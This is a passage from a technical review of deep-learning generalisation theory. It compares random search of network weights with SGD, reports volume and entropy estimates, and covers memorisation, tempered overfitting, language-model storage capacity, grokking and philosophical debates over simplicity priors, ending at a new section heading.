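Berchenko considers the functions that random trees of AND and OR gates compute. Suppose the target function has n input bits and the smallest tree that computes it has L gates. By an earlier theorem, a large random tree computes the target with probability at least ¼ × (1/8n)^L. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, n is 784, so each extra gate divides this lower limit by 6,272. Drawing trees until one fits a million random examples should then take at most roughly 6,272^L draws. A function that is right on at most 90% of images has a probability of at most 0.9^1,000,000, or about 10^-45,757, of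 fitting all the examples. If the target needs fewer than about 12,000 gates, the search is therefore very unlikely to draw such a function.

Buzaglo and colleagues prove a similar result for neural networks. They call the network whose weights the search draws the student, and assume that a narrower network, the teacher, produces the labels. Every weight takes one of Q values, including zero, with equal probability. The simplest case has d inputs, one hidden layer and no offsets, with h units in the student's hidden layer and h* in the teacher's. The student computes the teacher's function if h* of its units copy the teacher's weights and all its other units have an outgoing weight of zero. The weights leading into those silenced units can take any value. This fixes d × h* + h weights, so

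P(f*) ≥ Q^−(d × h* + h).

For a student with 784 inputs and 1,000 hidden units, a teacher with ten hidden units, and four possible values per weight, copying the teacher fixes 8,840 of the student's 785,000 weights. With 60,000 examples and δ = 5%, the bound on the error is 20%. Counting all the student's weights, as the classical formula does, gives a bound of about 1,800%. Doubling the student's width raises the 20% bound only to 23%.

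The proof formalizes an idea from the 2024 dispute over counting arguments, that simple functions leave more weights free. It does not require treating a network as a computer program.

The general theorem covers networks of any depth, if the teacher has the same depth as the student and each unit outputs zero when its input is zero. In a deeper network, a unit is silenced only if all its connections to the units in use in the next layer are zero, so extra width weakens the guarantee more. The effect is smaller if every unit has its own multiplier, as with batch normalisation, because a single zero then silences the unit. Buzaglo and colleagues also prove a version for continuous weights in networks with one hidden layer, which requires the training data to lie some distance from the boundaries at which the teacher's units switch. On data from a normal distribution, that distance was close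 to the limit of numerical precision, and the result was no better than with discrete weights.

For real tasks, the most important assumption is that a narrow teacher exists. Buzaglo and colleagues note that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST, so nobody knows how large a perfect teacher would have to be. They instead worked backwards from error rates on ImageNet. Their formula matches ResNet-18's 30% error if the teacher has one eighth of that network's channels, or about 241,000 weights. To match ResNet-50's 25% error, the teacher would need about 159,000 weights. Networks this small can compute complicated functions, but it seems optimistic to expect one to label ImageNet perfectly when far larger networks get a quarter of the images wrong. An extension of the theorem allows an imperfect teacher, but the number of examples required then grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

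### Sixteen handwritten digits

In 2022, Chiang, Ni and colleagues tried random search on real networks in *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*. They used LeNet, an early convolutional network, with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. Each task had two classes from MNIST or CIFAR-10 and 2 to 32 training images. The network is large enough to fit the training images while misclassifying 10,000 test images, so it could have overfitted badly.

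Random search reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's and did much better than linear models. Chiang and colleagues concluded that good solutions take up more of weight space than bad ones, and that this is enough for networks to generalise from small datasets. They called this the volume hypothesis. They also reported that wider random networks did better.

For larger training sets and more classes, they tried two other methods that use no gradients. One changes a single weight at a time, and the other looks for improvements near the best network so far. Both generalised about as well as SGD, but they move step by step from one network to a better one, so they do not sample in proportion to volume. In slides on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang acknowledges that these results do not directly support the hypothesis.

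Chiang and colleagues compared random networks only with SGD networks that had a similar loss, calculated after rescaling each layer's weights to a standard size. They rescaled the weights because multiplying them all by ten in a ReLU network without offsets changes no label but can bring the loss close to zero. According to the slides, SGD "would perform much much better" if the losses were not matched, because most of the networks that random search finds have a higher loss.

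Comparing randomly drawn and SGD-trained networks with the same loss tests whether gradient descent contributes anything beyond a low loss. But the volume hypothesis is about the typical network that fits S, and that network had a higher loss and lower accuracy than the ones SGD found. By the slides' own results, SGD was better than random search at finding networks that generalise.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found a second problem: the comparison depends on the starting weights. They used SGD and random search to fit LeNet to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, until each method had produced 2,000 networks that fit. With starting weights between −1 and 1, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on new images and random search 82.8%. With Kaiming initialisation, the standard method, which scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD's average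 rose to 96.3% and random search's did not change.

Only SGD depends on this scale. Large weights produce large outputs, so as soon as the labels are right, the loss is close to zero and the gradients are tiny, and SGD practically stops at the first network that fits. With smaller weights, SGD keeps changing the network after it fits, and the decision boundary moves away from the training images.

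Peleg and Hein checked whether this extra training explained the whole difference. After a single pass through the data from standard starting weights, SGD networks had losses similar to those of random networks but were still more accurate at the same loss. Running SGD on networks found by random search almost always improved them, and the results were about as good as those from standard starting weights. Peleg and Hein conclude that the functions SGD finds occupy only a small part of the volume that fits the data.

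Both sides of the dispute can cite these results. Guessing would score 50%, so random search achieves about 70% of SGD's improvement over guessing, from 16 images and without gradient descent. That is good evidence that the prior works against overfitting. But random search has an error rate of 17.2%, more than four times SGD's 3.7%. If training followed the prior closely, as premise 5 requires, the two rates would be about the same.

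### Wider and deeper networks

Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar rescaled losses and inferred that good solutions take up more volume as networks get wider. Peleg and Hein objected that this rescaling divides by the overall size of each layer's weights, which isn't comparable across widths. They instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output can change with the input, so that the loss reflects distance from the decision boundary. Among random networks with similar losses under this rescaling, the wider ones did worse. Because the choice of rescaling can reverse the conclusion, Peleg and Hein relied on average test accuracy, which involves no rescaling.

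They varied the width of a fully connected network, LeNet and a small ResNet, with up to 32 training images from MNIST or 24 from CIFAR-10. SGD improved with width, but random search hardly changed, apart from a slight improvement for LeNet on CIFAR-10. P(S) also stayed the same. Width therefore helped by leading SGD to networks with decision boundaries further from the data. The extra weights did not make random networks overfit more, which agrees with the weak dependence on width in Buzaglo and colleagues' theorem.

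Depth had the opposite effect. As Peleg and Hein added layers, random search got worse, and SGD got worse or stayed the same. P(S) also fell, so a smaller share of the deeper networks fitted the data. They attribute the worse results to the prior, since it affects both methods, but they make this claim only for small training sets.

In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved results about width and depth in a simpler model called matrix factorisation. The task is to recover a hidden table of numbers from a few measurements of it. The model multiplies several tables of weights to produce its own table, and random search draws the weights until the product agrees with the measurements.

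A two-by-two table shows the effect of width. Suppose we measure three of its entries, 1 and 2 in the top row and 3 below the 1. If the model has width 1, every entry is a row number times a column number, so the missing entry must be 2 × 3 / 1 = 6. With a larger width, every entry is a sum of several such products. If the weights are independent and centred on zero, the entries become independent of each other as the width grows, so in the limit the three known entries give no information about the fourth.

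Alexander and colleagues prove that random search falls to chance level in this way as width increases, while gradient descent can still recover the table. They describe this as the first proof that random search does worse than gradient descent in some setting. They also prove that random search improves with depth. Multiplying more random tables of fixed size brings the product closer to the width-1 form, so a simple hidden table becomes easier to recover.

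The result on width does not carry over directly to image classifiers. In a wide ReLU network with random weights, the outputs for similar images remain correlated, so the labels of some images contain information about the labels of others. Consistent with this, Peleg and Hein found that random search did not get worse as networks got wider. The two studies' results also differ on depth. The theorem concerns hidden tables with a simple form, while the networks in Peleg and Hein's experiments had to separate photographs or digits using a handful of examples.

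### Random networks that beat SGD

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability*, estimated volumes of weight space for training sets much too large for random search. They adapted methods from molecular simulation, treating each weight as an atom's coordinate and the training loss as energy. In physics, entropy is the logarithm of the number or volume of states that share the same large-scale properties. Here it is the logarithm of the volume of weights with a given training loss and test accuracy. A random network with a given low loss is most likely to have the test accuracy with the highest entropy at that loss.

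The four tasks covered arithmetic, tabular data, images and text. The highest-entropy networks generally did better on new data than networks trained with SGD. Yang and colleagues call this the high-entropy advantage, and conclude that, at low training loss, networks that generalise occupy more of weight space than those that do not. A forerunner of the study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), reports that on a small problem with spirals of points, the most common networks with zero training error had high test accuracy, which rose with network depth.

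This is the strongest support for the volume hypothesis as a claim about weight space, but it is weaker support for the claim that volume explains training. If SGD chose networks in proportion to their volume, it would do as well as the highest-entropy networks, not worse. An advantage for random networks is therefore evidence against premise 5, just as SGD's advantage was in Peleg and Hein's experiments.

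According to the version published in 2026, the advantage was larger in narrow networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough. This fits the finding that extra width helps SGD more than it helps random search. A follow-up, *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, reports a larger advantage in tasks where the network first memorises the data and generalises only much later. It attributes the delay to optimisers that reduce the loss too quickly and get stuck among networks that do not generalise.

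### Counting networks with the Wang-Landau method

So random networks did worse than SGD with 32 or fewer training examples, but often did better with many more. In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Ari Pakman, Lior Kreimer and Yakir Berchenko suggest that the amount of data explains the difference. They tested this on training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from ten classes. An unbiased random search would need 10^600 draws to fit 600 labels, so it is infeasible at this size.

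They used networks in which every weight is either −1 or +1. A network with N weights has 2^N possible settings, so volume is just a count of settings. This also removes the problem of rescaling, because multiplying a layer by ten would give weights that aren't allowed. They wanted to find g(A, Q), the number of settings with training accuracy A and test accuracy Q, for each A and Q.

The Wang-Landau method, which physicists devised in 2001, estimates such counts with a random walk. Suppose that there are only three levels of accuracy, containing 1,000,000 networks, 1,000 networks and one network. A walk that flips weights at random would spend almost all its time in the first level. To even this out, the walk accepts a move from a level with g networks to a level with g′ networks with probability

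min(1, g/g′).

It always accepts a move into a rarer level, but accepts a move from the second level to the first only once in 1,000 tries. In the long run, it spends equal time in all three levels.

The researchers don't yet know the counts they want to find, so the method starts with every estimate set to 1. After each step, it multiplies the estimate for the current level by a factor, which starts at about 2.718. The estimates for crowded levels rise quickly, and the rule then steers the walk toward other levels. Once the walk has visited all the levels about equally often, the method replaces the factor with its square root and starts counting visits again. When the factor is almost exactly 1, the estimates hardly change, and their ratios approximate those of the true counts.

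Pakman and colleagues ran four or six walks at once on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let neighbouring walks exchange networks. Each step flipped between three and nine weights and then tested the new network on the full training set and 10,000 test images. The longest computation ran for 969 million steps per walk and took 27 days.

Among the networks that fitted every training image, the number with a given test accuracy fell so steeply on both sides of its peak that random search would almost certainly find a network near the peak. The table gives the test accuracy at the peak for the basic network, which has one convolutional layer and 75,958 weights, and the average test accuracy of trained networks. "Gradient descent" uses the whole training set at every step, and SGD uses small batches.

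| Dataset | Training images | Random networks that fit | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

On MNIST, the advantage of gradient descent over random networks shrank from 30.2 percentage points with 30 training images to 13.5 with 600. Guessing would score 10%, so the prior alone provided 38% of gradient descent's improvement over guessing with 30 images and 83% with 600. Gradient descent did better without the random noise of SGD in 16 of the 18 combinations of dataset, size and architecture, so the noise was not the source of the advantage.

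The trend is less clear if we compare the ratio of errors. With 30 MNIST images, random networks made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 they made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the deeper and wider networks on MNIST, but on Fashion-MNIST it fell for all three architectures, from 1.7 to 1.4 for the basic one. Even in percentage points, the gap did not always shrink steadily. For the deeper network on MNIST, it fell from 25.7 to 8.3 and then rose to 12.6.

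Wider random networks did better than the basic ones in nearly every case, and extra depth had mixed effects. Peleg and Hein had found that width did not help and depth did harm. Pakman and colleagues attribute the difference to the particular networks and datasets, which is reasonable given that the theory of matrix factorisation gives a third result.

### What the amount of data does and does not explain

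These results show that SGD's large advantage on a few dozen images does not reliably predict its advantage on several hundred. They partly reconcile Peleg and Hein's findings with those of Yang and colleagues. But random networks did worse than trained ones in every comparison, including those with 600 images, so the experiment did not reproduce the advantage Yang and colleagues found for random networks.

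The two earlier studies also differ in what they require of a random network. Peleg and Hein accept any network that gets the training labels right, as do Pakman and colleagues. Yang and colleagues look at networks with a low training loss, which generally means that the network scores the right answers well above the wrong ones. The Gaussian process estimates, which nearly matched SGD on 10,000 digits, also required outputs close to −1 or +1, not just the right sign. Chiang and colleagues found that random search did as well as SGD only when they compared networks with similar losses. On images, then, random sampling has done about as well as SGD when the condition was stricter than fitting the labels. Pakman and colleagues varied the amount of data but not this condition, so they cannot tell how much of the disagreement is due to each.

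In Buzaglo and colleagues' proof, a simple function gains volume because a weight of zero switches off a unit, and all the weights leading into that unit can then take any value. Weights in a binary network are either −1 or +1, so no single weight can do this. The random binary networks still scored far above chance, so some other redundancy must favour functions that generalise, such as units that cancel each other out. This bias may differ in strength from the one in ordinary networks. Gradient descent cannot make small changes to a weight that has only two values, so Pakman and colleagues trained them with a method that adjusts a hidden continuous copy of each weight and uses only the copy's sign in the network. The gap between this method and random sampling may therefore differ from the gap for ordinary SGD.

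Six hundred images are also only 1% of MNIST's training set. The gap for the basic network narrowed by about three points between 300 and 600 images, and with more images it could close, level off or reverse. The Gaussian process estimates suggest a slight reversal by 10,000 images, but they are for much wider networks, two classes and the stricter condition on the outputs.

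## 2020 to 2026: the cases in which trained networks do memorise

Trained networks sometimes store individual examples, but the function a network learns is overfit only if it has high error outside the training set S. A network could follow a correct rule on 49,900 training images, store the other 100 as special cases, and still label nearly all new images correctly.

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defines memorisation one example at a time. Train a network many times on S, and many times on S with example i left out. The memorisation score of example i is

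P(right on i after training with it) − P(right on i after training without it).

The score is close to 1 if the network gets an example right only when trained on it, and close to 0 if it can get the example right by training on the others. Averaged over examples and training sets, the score equals the gap between training and test accuracy. A network that gets every training label right and 85% of new ones has an average score of about 0.15, so it has memorised a good deal without being seriously overfit.

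### Rare examples

Feldman argues that some of this memorisation is necessary. Photographs of birds include common species in ordinary poses, but also rare species and odd angles that may appear only once in a training set. Suppose the data consist of many such types, and the label of one cannot be worked out from the others. When a type appears once in S, the learner can either store its label or guess.

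Storing the label helps if the type makes up about one example in n, where n is the size of the training set, because new examples of the type will probably appear. It makes almost no difference if the type is far rarer. But a learner cannot tell from a single example which case applies, so to store the useful labels it must also store the useless ones.

Feldman considers a case with 50,000 types, where the ith most common has a frequency proportional to 1/i, and 50,000 training examples. About 17% of the examples are then the only ones of their type. With ten equally common classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these single examples has an error about seven percentage points higher. The argument for fitting them applies even if some of their labels are wrong, because the given label is still the best guess available when an example has no others like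 it. The learner should ignore a wrong label only when there are many similar examples to compare it with.

Memorisation of this kind fits the complexity argument. If rare types follow no common rule, the target function has a long description, and every function that fits S must encode the labels of the rare types in S. The simplest such function is correct on the common types and on the rare types whose labels it stores. Feldman's argument gives reason to doubt the assumption that real targets are simple, since a long tail of special cases can take many bits to describe.

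The conclusion depends on how unpredictable the rare types are. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) reports that later experiments on images and text supported Feldman's model, but that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings carry over to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples can also help a network handle new combinations of their features.

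### Wrong labels

A network that fits wrong labels stores false information. In *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic*, Mallinar, Simon and colleagues (2022) sort learning methods by how their test error changes as the training set grows without limit while a fixed share of its labels stays wrong.

| Type of overfitting | Test error as the training set grows | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Approaches the lowest possible | Networks stopped early |
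| Tempered | Settles between the lowest possible and guessing | Networks trained until they fit every label; copying the nearest training example |
| Catastrophic | Rises to the level of guessing, or without limit if the outputs are continuous | Regression with just enough parameters to fit the data |

The middle case arises, for example, when a method copies the label of the nearest training example. If 10% of the training labels are wrong, the method copies a wrong label about 10% of the time, however many examples it has.

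Mallinar and colleagues found the same pattern in a large ResNet trained to fit CIFAR-10 images of animals and vehicles. Flipping more of the training labels raised its test error, and adding more data did not bring the error back to zero. On a two-class version of MNIST, a fully connected network was benign after one pass through the data and tempered once it had fitted every label. Theorists had proved that several methods overfit benignly, but mostly when the inputs have more dimensions than there are training examples.

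On the seven-bit problem with five wrong labels among the 64 in S, the most probable single function reproduces the wrong labels and follows the rule elsewhere. That might seem to predict benign overfitting, but there are many functions that make further exceptions among the 64 unseen inputs. If P(f) halves with each extra bit, the functions with e further exceptions have a total weight proportional to

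C(64, e) / C(128, e + 5),

which is largest at e = 5. The function with no further exceptions has only about 1.5% of the posterior probability. A random network that fits these labels would therefore tend to make mistakes on unseen inputs at about the same rate as the mistakes in its training labels.

Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove a result of this kind for deep networks. A teacher network produces the labels, and noise flips each one independently with probability ε. They consider two ways of choosing a network that fits all the noisy labels: take the one with the fewest weights at a given depth, or use random search. In both cases, the probability that the network disagrees with a new noisy label approaches

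2ε(1 − ε).

When a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the network gets the true label wrong with probability ε. With 10% flipped, it gets 10% of the true labels wrong but disagrees with 18% of new noisy labels, because 10% of those labels are themselves wrong.

The proof starts from the number of bits needed to specify which of N labels are flipped. This is about N × H(ε), where H(ε) = −ε log2 ε − (1 − ε) log2(1 − ε). For 10,000 examples with 10% flipped, it is about 4,700 bits, compared with 10,000 for completely random labels. Harel and colleagues build a network with roughly this many weights that outputs 1 on the flipped examples, place it beside a copy of the teacher, and reverse the teacher's answer whenever it outputs 1. The memorising part generates a pattern over all possible inputs that is right on S but can reverse answers elsewhere too. It does not store a list of the flipped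 inputs, which would take many bits when inputs are long.

As in Buzaglo and colleagues' proof, switching off the spare units of a wider network keeps the probability of fitting S from becoming too small. A bound much like the PAC-Bayes guarantee based on P(S) then limits the error. Even if the flips depend on the inputs, the error on noisy labels is at most about 1 − 2^(−H(ε)), or 28% when ε is 10%.

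These networks are unusual in that their weights and unit outputs are all 0 or 1, and they need at least 16 layers, each wider than about N^(3/4) units. The total number of units must also be small compared with N, although the number of weights can be much larger. The theorem does not cover SGD, which can do worse than the prior on noisy labels, as it did in the odd-or-even MNIST runs with 20% of the labels randomised.

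A preference for simplicity does not prevent overfitting when the learner must fit noisy labels. Harel and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Manoj and Srebro that even the shortest computer program that fits noisy data overfits. The overfitting is tempered, meaning that fitting every wrong label increases error on new data in proportion to the noise but does not reduce the network to guessing. The complexity argument thus explains the case of noisy labels, provided one counts all the functions that fit and not just the simplest.

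### How much a language model can store

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and their training text is full of names and numbers that no general rule predicts. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) use compression to measure how much a model stores. The better a model predicts a text, the fewer bits it takes to encode that text. They define a text's "unintended memorisation" as the number of bits the trained model saves beyond those saved by a reference model, which represents general knowledge of the language.

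To measure the most a model can memorise, they trained small transformers on strings of 64 tokens, each drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Every string contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits, and there is no rule to learn, so a model can shorten the strings' encoding only by memorising them. As they added strings, the number of bits stored rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 strings. Across models the limit was about 3.6 bits per parameter, and doubling the numerical precision from 16 to 32 bits raised it only from 3.51 to 3.83. These are lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the most efficient way to store the data.

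Other measurements are lower, and they depend on what the model stores and how often it sees it. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) reviews work in which transformers stored 2 bits of made-up facts per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports at least 2.00 bits per parameter for an adapter (a small set of extra weights) attached to a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits per parameter as the plausible range.

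Morris and colleagues give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens of text, which take up about 7,000 gigabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could store about 3.6 gigabytes. Even if the text compressed to a tenth of its size, it would be nearly 200 times larger than that. Such a model cannot be a lookup table for its training data, and no setting of its weights fits all of S.

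Large language models therefore lie mostly outside the complexity argument. The argument addresses why training avoids overfit functions that the network could represent, but these models cannot represent a function that interpolates their training data, so premise 1 fails. Their limited capacity is enough to rule out complete memorisation, though it does not explain which general patterns they learn instead.

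The argument does apply when the text is small enough to store. Morris and colleagues trained models on different amounts of real text and found that performance on new text got worse as the information in the dataset approached the model's capacity, then improved once the dataset exceeded that capacity. They suggest that a model has to share information between passages when it can no longer store them separately. Fitting a finite text exactly resembles fitting wrong labels, because the model must store many arbitrary choices. Even someone who knew English perfectly couldn't predict every next word.

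A model can memorise rare items and still generalise because it does not have to spread its capacity evenly. In the example above, 3.6 gigabytes comes to about 0.002 bits per training token. General patterns predict most text reasonably well, so the model can use its capacity for the items they predict badly, especially those it sees many times. When Morris and colleagues removed duplicates and made the dataset large enough, their models completed passages from the training text no more often than unseen passages, so correct completions of the training text were evidence of generalisation rather than storage. That result concerns average passages without repeats, so it does not apply to a name or quotation that appears a thousand times.

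### Networks that memorise first and generalise later

In one well-known case, training produces overfit functions and keeps them for a long time. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained a transformer with about 400,000 parameters on division modulo 97, using half of the 97 × 96 = 9,312 possible problems. The network got nearly all the training problems right in under 1,000 steps. It showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000, and needed close to a million steps to get nearly all the unseen problems right. Power and colleagues called this delayed generalisation grokking.

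For most of that time, the network computed an overfit function. Storing the 4,656 training answers separately takes about 31,000 bits, while a program for modular division takes far fewer, so the memorising function should have been much less probable. Mingard and colleagues stopped most of their training runs as soon as the network fitted S. Doing the same here would have produced a network that had learned nothing about unseen problems.

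The delay depends on the amount of data. With larger training sets, training and test accuracy rose almost together. On another task, which involved combining permutations of five objects, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40% to 50% when the training set was about a quarter of all problems. Removing data shortens the description of a memorised solution but not of the rule, so the complexity argument would suggest an effect in this direction, though it does not cover training time.

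One possible explanation is that memorising functions are not rare. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* tests this by estimating volumes of weight space for a one-layer transformer on arithmetic modulo 67. The researchers used a molecular-simulation version of the Wang-Landau method and kept the weights within about the range that normal training reaches. For x + y and x² + y, two tasks that networks grok, networks that generalise occupied most of the volume at low training loss. For x³ + xy² + y, networks that fail to generalise occupied most of it. Power and colleagues had found that networks never learned this third operation modulo 97, even when trained on 95% of the problems. Its formula is only slightly longer than the others, so volume was a better guide than formula length to what networks could learn.

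The memorising function, then, does seem to be the rarer one, and the network learns it first because training does not draw functions at random. The study compares training to making glass. A liquid that cools slowly can settle into an orderly crystal, but if it cools fast, its molecules get stuck in a disordered arrangement that then changes very slowly. If training loss corresponds to energy, an optimiser that cuts the loss quickly leaves the network at the nearest function that fits the training data. Once the loss is small, the gradients are small too, so the weights take a long time to drift into the larger region where networks generalise.

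The researchers also looked for a bottleneck, meaning a range of intermediate test accuracies that very few networks have, and found none. This counts against an earlier theory that grokking resembles the freezing of water, in which a system has to cross a barrier. But their map sorts networks only by training loss and test accuracy, so it could miss a bottleneck that depends on something else. *Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) points out that the analysis does not directly describe how the weights move, and simply attributes the delay to weak gradients.

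Two further experiments support the comparison with glass. When the researchers held the overall size of the weights fixed at a suitable value, the delay largely disappeared and training stayed close to the networks with the largest volume. They also built an optimiser that keeps the weights moving at random while it lowers the loss. Networks trained with it generalised after about 2,000 steps, no sooner than with the standard optimiser AdamW, but they hardly memorised first.

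A rival account, *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022), attributes grokking to the size of the weights. Large weights can fit the training data, but test error is low only in an intermediate range, which the network reaches later. In the second experiment, however, the random-motion optimiser found networks that generalised while their weights kept growing. The size of the weights clearly affects the delay, but networks can generalise without shrinking their weights.

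Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, describe grokking as a race. They trained small transformers of many sizes on modular division and measured how long each took to generalise. They also measured how long each took to memorise the same number of random answers. The memorising time depended almost entirely on f, the share of the network's storage capacity that the answers would fill:

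memorising time ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 f) passes through the data.

A network that needs a tenth of its capacity to memorise the training data does so in about 37 passes, while one that needs half takes about 3,100. Memorising time therefore falls steeply as networks grow, while generalising time falls less steeply. Small networks generalised without delay, even when they had ample capacity to memorise (about 0.785 bits per parameter in these experiments). Consistent grokking began near the size at which the two times cross, typically with about 32% fewer parameters than that size.

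This result explains which kind of function training finds first better than volume can. A network that has room for a memorising function will not necessarily find it first, and the greater volume of the generalising functions does not guarantee that training will find one of those first. Part of the result is close to a restatement, because the "generalising time" comes from ordinary training runs in which the network may also be memorising. Song and Ye acknowledge this. The informative part is that the time to fit random answers predicts when networks will memorise real ones.

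Grokking may also have more than one cause. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking in linear regression and Gaussian processes. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reproduces a sudden late drop in test error in a linear network that cannot memorise its data, so not every such delay requires memorisation.

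The arithmetic experiments support the complexity argument's premises about volume. However, they contradict premise 5, that training roughly follows the prior, at least for networks that have only just fitted their data. Longer training may not entirely remove this difference between training and the prior. In *The Grokked Illusion* (2026), researchers took networks that had already generalised on modular arithmetic and made them memorise new, noisy data. Networks sampled from the largest volumes kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while those trained with AdamW fell to about 75%.

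## 2024 to 2026: which notion of simplicity the argument needs

One can estimate how much of weight space a function fills without any notion of simplicity. The notion enters when the argument tries to explain the result: overfit functions are complex, and complex functions have low prior probability. Two philosophy papers from 2026, *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* and *Solomonoff induction*, question how much this explains. (They are not independent criticisms, because Tom Sterkenburg wrote the second and co-wrote the first.)

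### The circularity objection

From any prior, we can build a code like the one behind the compression bound, in which the most probable functions have the shortest names. If a network gave most of its weight space to lookup tables, its code would give lookup tables the shortest names, and we could say that this network also has a simplicity bias. *Solomonoff induction* makes the general point that every computable predictor corresponds to some measure of description length and so has some simplicity bias. "Overfit functions are complex" might then mean only "overfit functions are improbable".

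Switching between two fixed languages changes a string's Kolmogorov complexity K by at most a constant, which becomes negligible relative to length as strings get longer. This doesn't make simplicity independent of language for a fixed string, because we can pick a language that describes that string as briefly as we like. A function of seven bits is a fixed string, so for any overfit function we choose, some language gives it a one-digit name.

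Ebtekar and colleagues use their modulo-19 example to show that a simple function and an overfit one can look equally well supported. One could search for a function that fits the three training examples among the 361 of the form ax + b or the 361 of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b. In each family, the first two examples leave one candidate, and the third confirms it. The candidates are x and the overfit function x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11). The families are the same size, and the data don't favour either one. A preference for low-degree polynomials would select x here, but it would fail badly on a simple step function that equals 0 for inputs up to 9 and 10 for larger inputs.

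According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explanations of deep learning have quietly changed what "simple" applies to. The classical guarantee depends on how many functions are on a list, not on what they are like. On the seven-bit problem, we could list 2^20 random strings of 128 coin tosses before seeing any data. With 95% confidence, any function on the list that fits 64 examples would have an error of at most 26%, even though nearly all the functions are as complex as possible. The list would be useless in practice, because the chance that it contains a function that fits is about one in 18 trillion. The number of parameters is no better as a guide, since the curves sin(αx) have a single parameter but infinite VC dimension.

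The newer explanations rely on the simplicity of the individual function that training finds. Sterkenburg and his co-authors know of no theorem that connects this kind of simplicity to accuracy on new data. They argue that explanations now rely on the word "simplicity" where they used to rely on a theorem. They also discuss PAC-Bayes guarantees, which can be informative for large networks, but point out that these are tight only if the prior suits the data.

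### What simplicity has to explain

The objection is weaker against premise 2, that overfit functions are complex when the data have structure, than it first appears. The counting argument for this premise relies only on the limited number of short descriptions, and the same limit holds in every language. But we must fix the language before drawing the training inputs. The family x³ − 4x² + ax + b breaks this rule, because Ebtekar and colleagues built it from the inputs 4, 8 and 11. If the target is x and we draw three fresh inputs at random, the overfit function has only a 1 in 969 chance of fitting them.

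But if the target is the longer formula, x also fits only once in 969 tries. The choice of language determines whether the target is simple, not whether overfit functions are complex.

The same count applies to priors. At most 2^30 functions can have a probability of 2^-30 or more, so under any prior fixed in advance, the badly overfit functions that fit S will nearly always be individually improbable. Whether a random network that fits S generalises then depends on how the target's probability, P(f*), compares with theirs. Buzaglo and colleagues' guarantee for random search uses only P(f*) and the number of examples, not complexity.

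Simplicity still has to explain which targets have a large P(f*). A language built from the network's own prior cannot explain this, because building it requires knowing P(f). A measure fixed in advance can be used to make predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

Lempel-Ziv complexity passes this test on the seven-bit problem. Its inventors published it in 1976 for other purposes, and the highest probability of any function with a given score falls as the score rises. This relationship could have failed to hold, as it did for Dingle and colleagues' random matrices. *Solomonoff induction* calls the match between a network's prior and a compression algorithm "interesting and possibly significant", but only a starting point for explaining generalisation. It objects to treating the match as a sign that networks approximate a universal standard of simplicity.

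This reply has limits, because some functions with short descriptions, such as parity, have a low prior probability. Complexity predicts the broad shape of the prior much better than the prior probability P(f*) of a particular target function.

Defenders can also point out that several measures of complexity agree, so the result is unlikely to be an artifact of one compressor. However, all of them give low scores to constant or nearly constant functions, and random networks produce many of these. The measures can disagree sharply on other functions, such as one that copies a single input bit. Agreement on a random sample of functions from these networks is therefore weaker evidence than agreement on functions that output equal numbers of zeros and ones would be.

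Keinath-Esmail and Ard Louis, one of the Oxford researchers behind the simplicity-bias experiments, answer the complaint about language differently in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms* (2025). They argue that dependence on language is "not a bug", because how easily a learner can find a function also depends on how it represents functions. For example, some logical functions can be written as an OR of three groups, each of which is an AND of inputs. Finding an expression of this form that fits the data is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. But each of these functions can also be written as an AND of ORs, and it is easy to find an expression of that form that fits the data.

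Their paper responds to Daniel Herrmann, who later co-wrote *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*. In 2020, Herrmann argued that a learner limited to the most complex functions would have the same guarantee as one limited to equally many simple ones. Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that descriptions can be arbitrarily long, so there may be no most complex function to start from. But complexity has a minimum, so a learner that knows nothing about the target can start there and raise the limit until some function fits. They regard this as a practical advantage and agree with Herrmann that it isn't evidence that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true.

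### Why the targets should be simple

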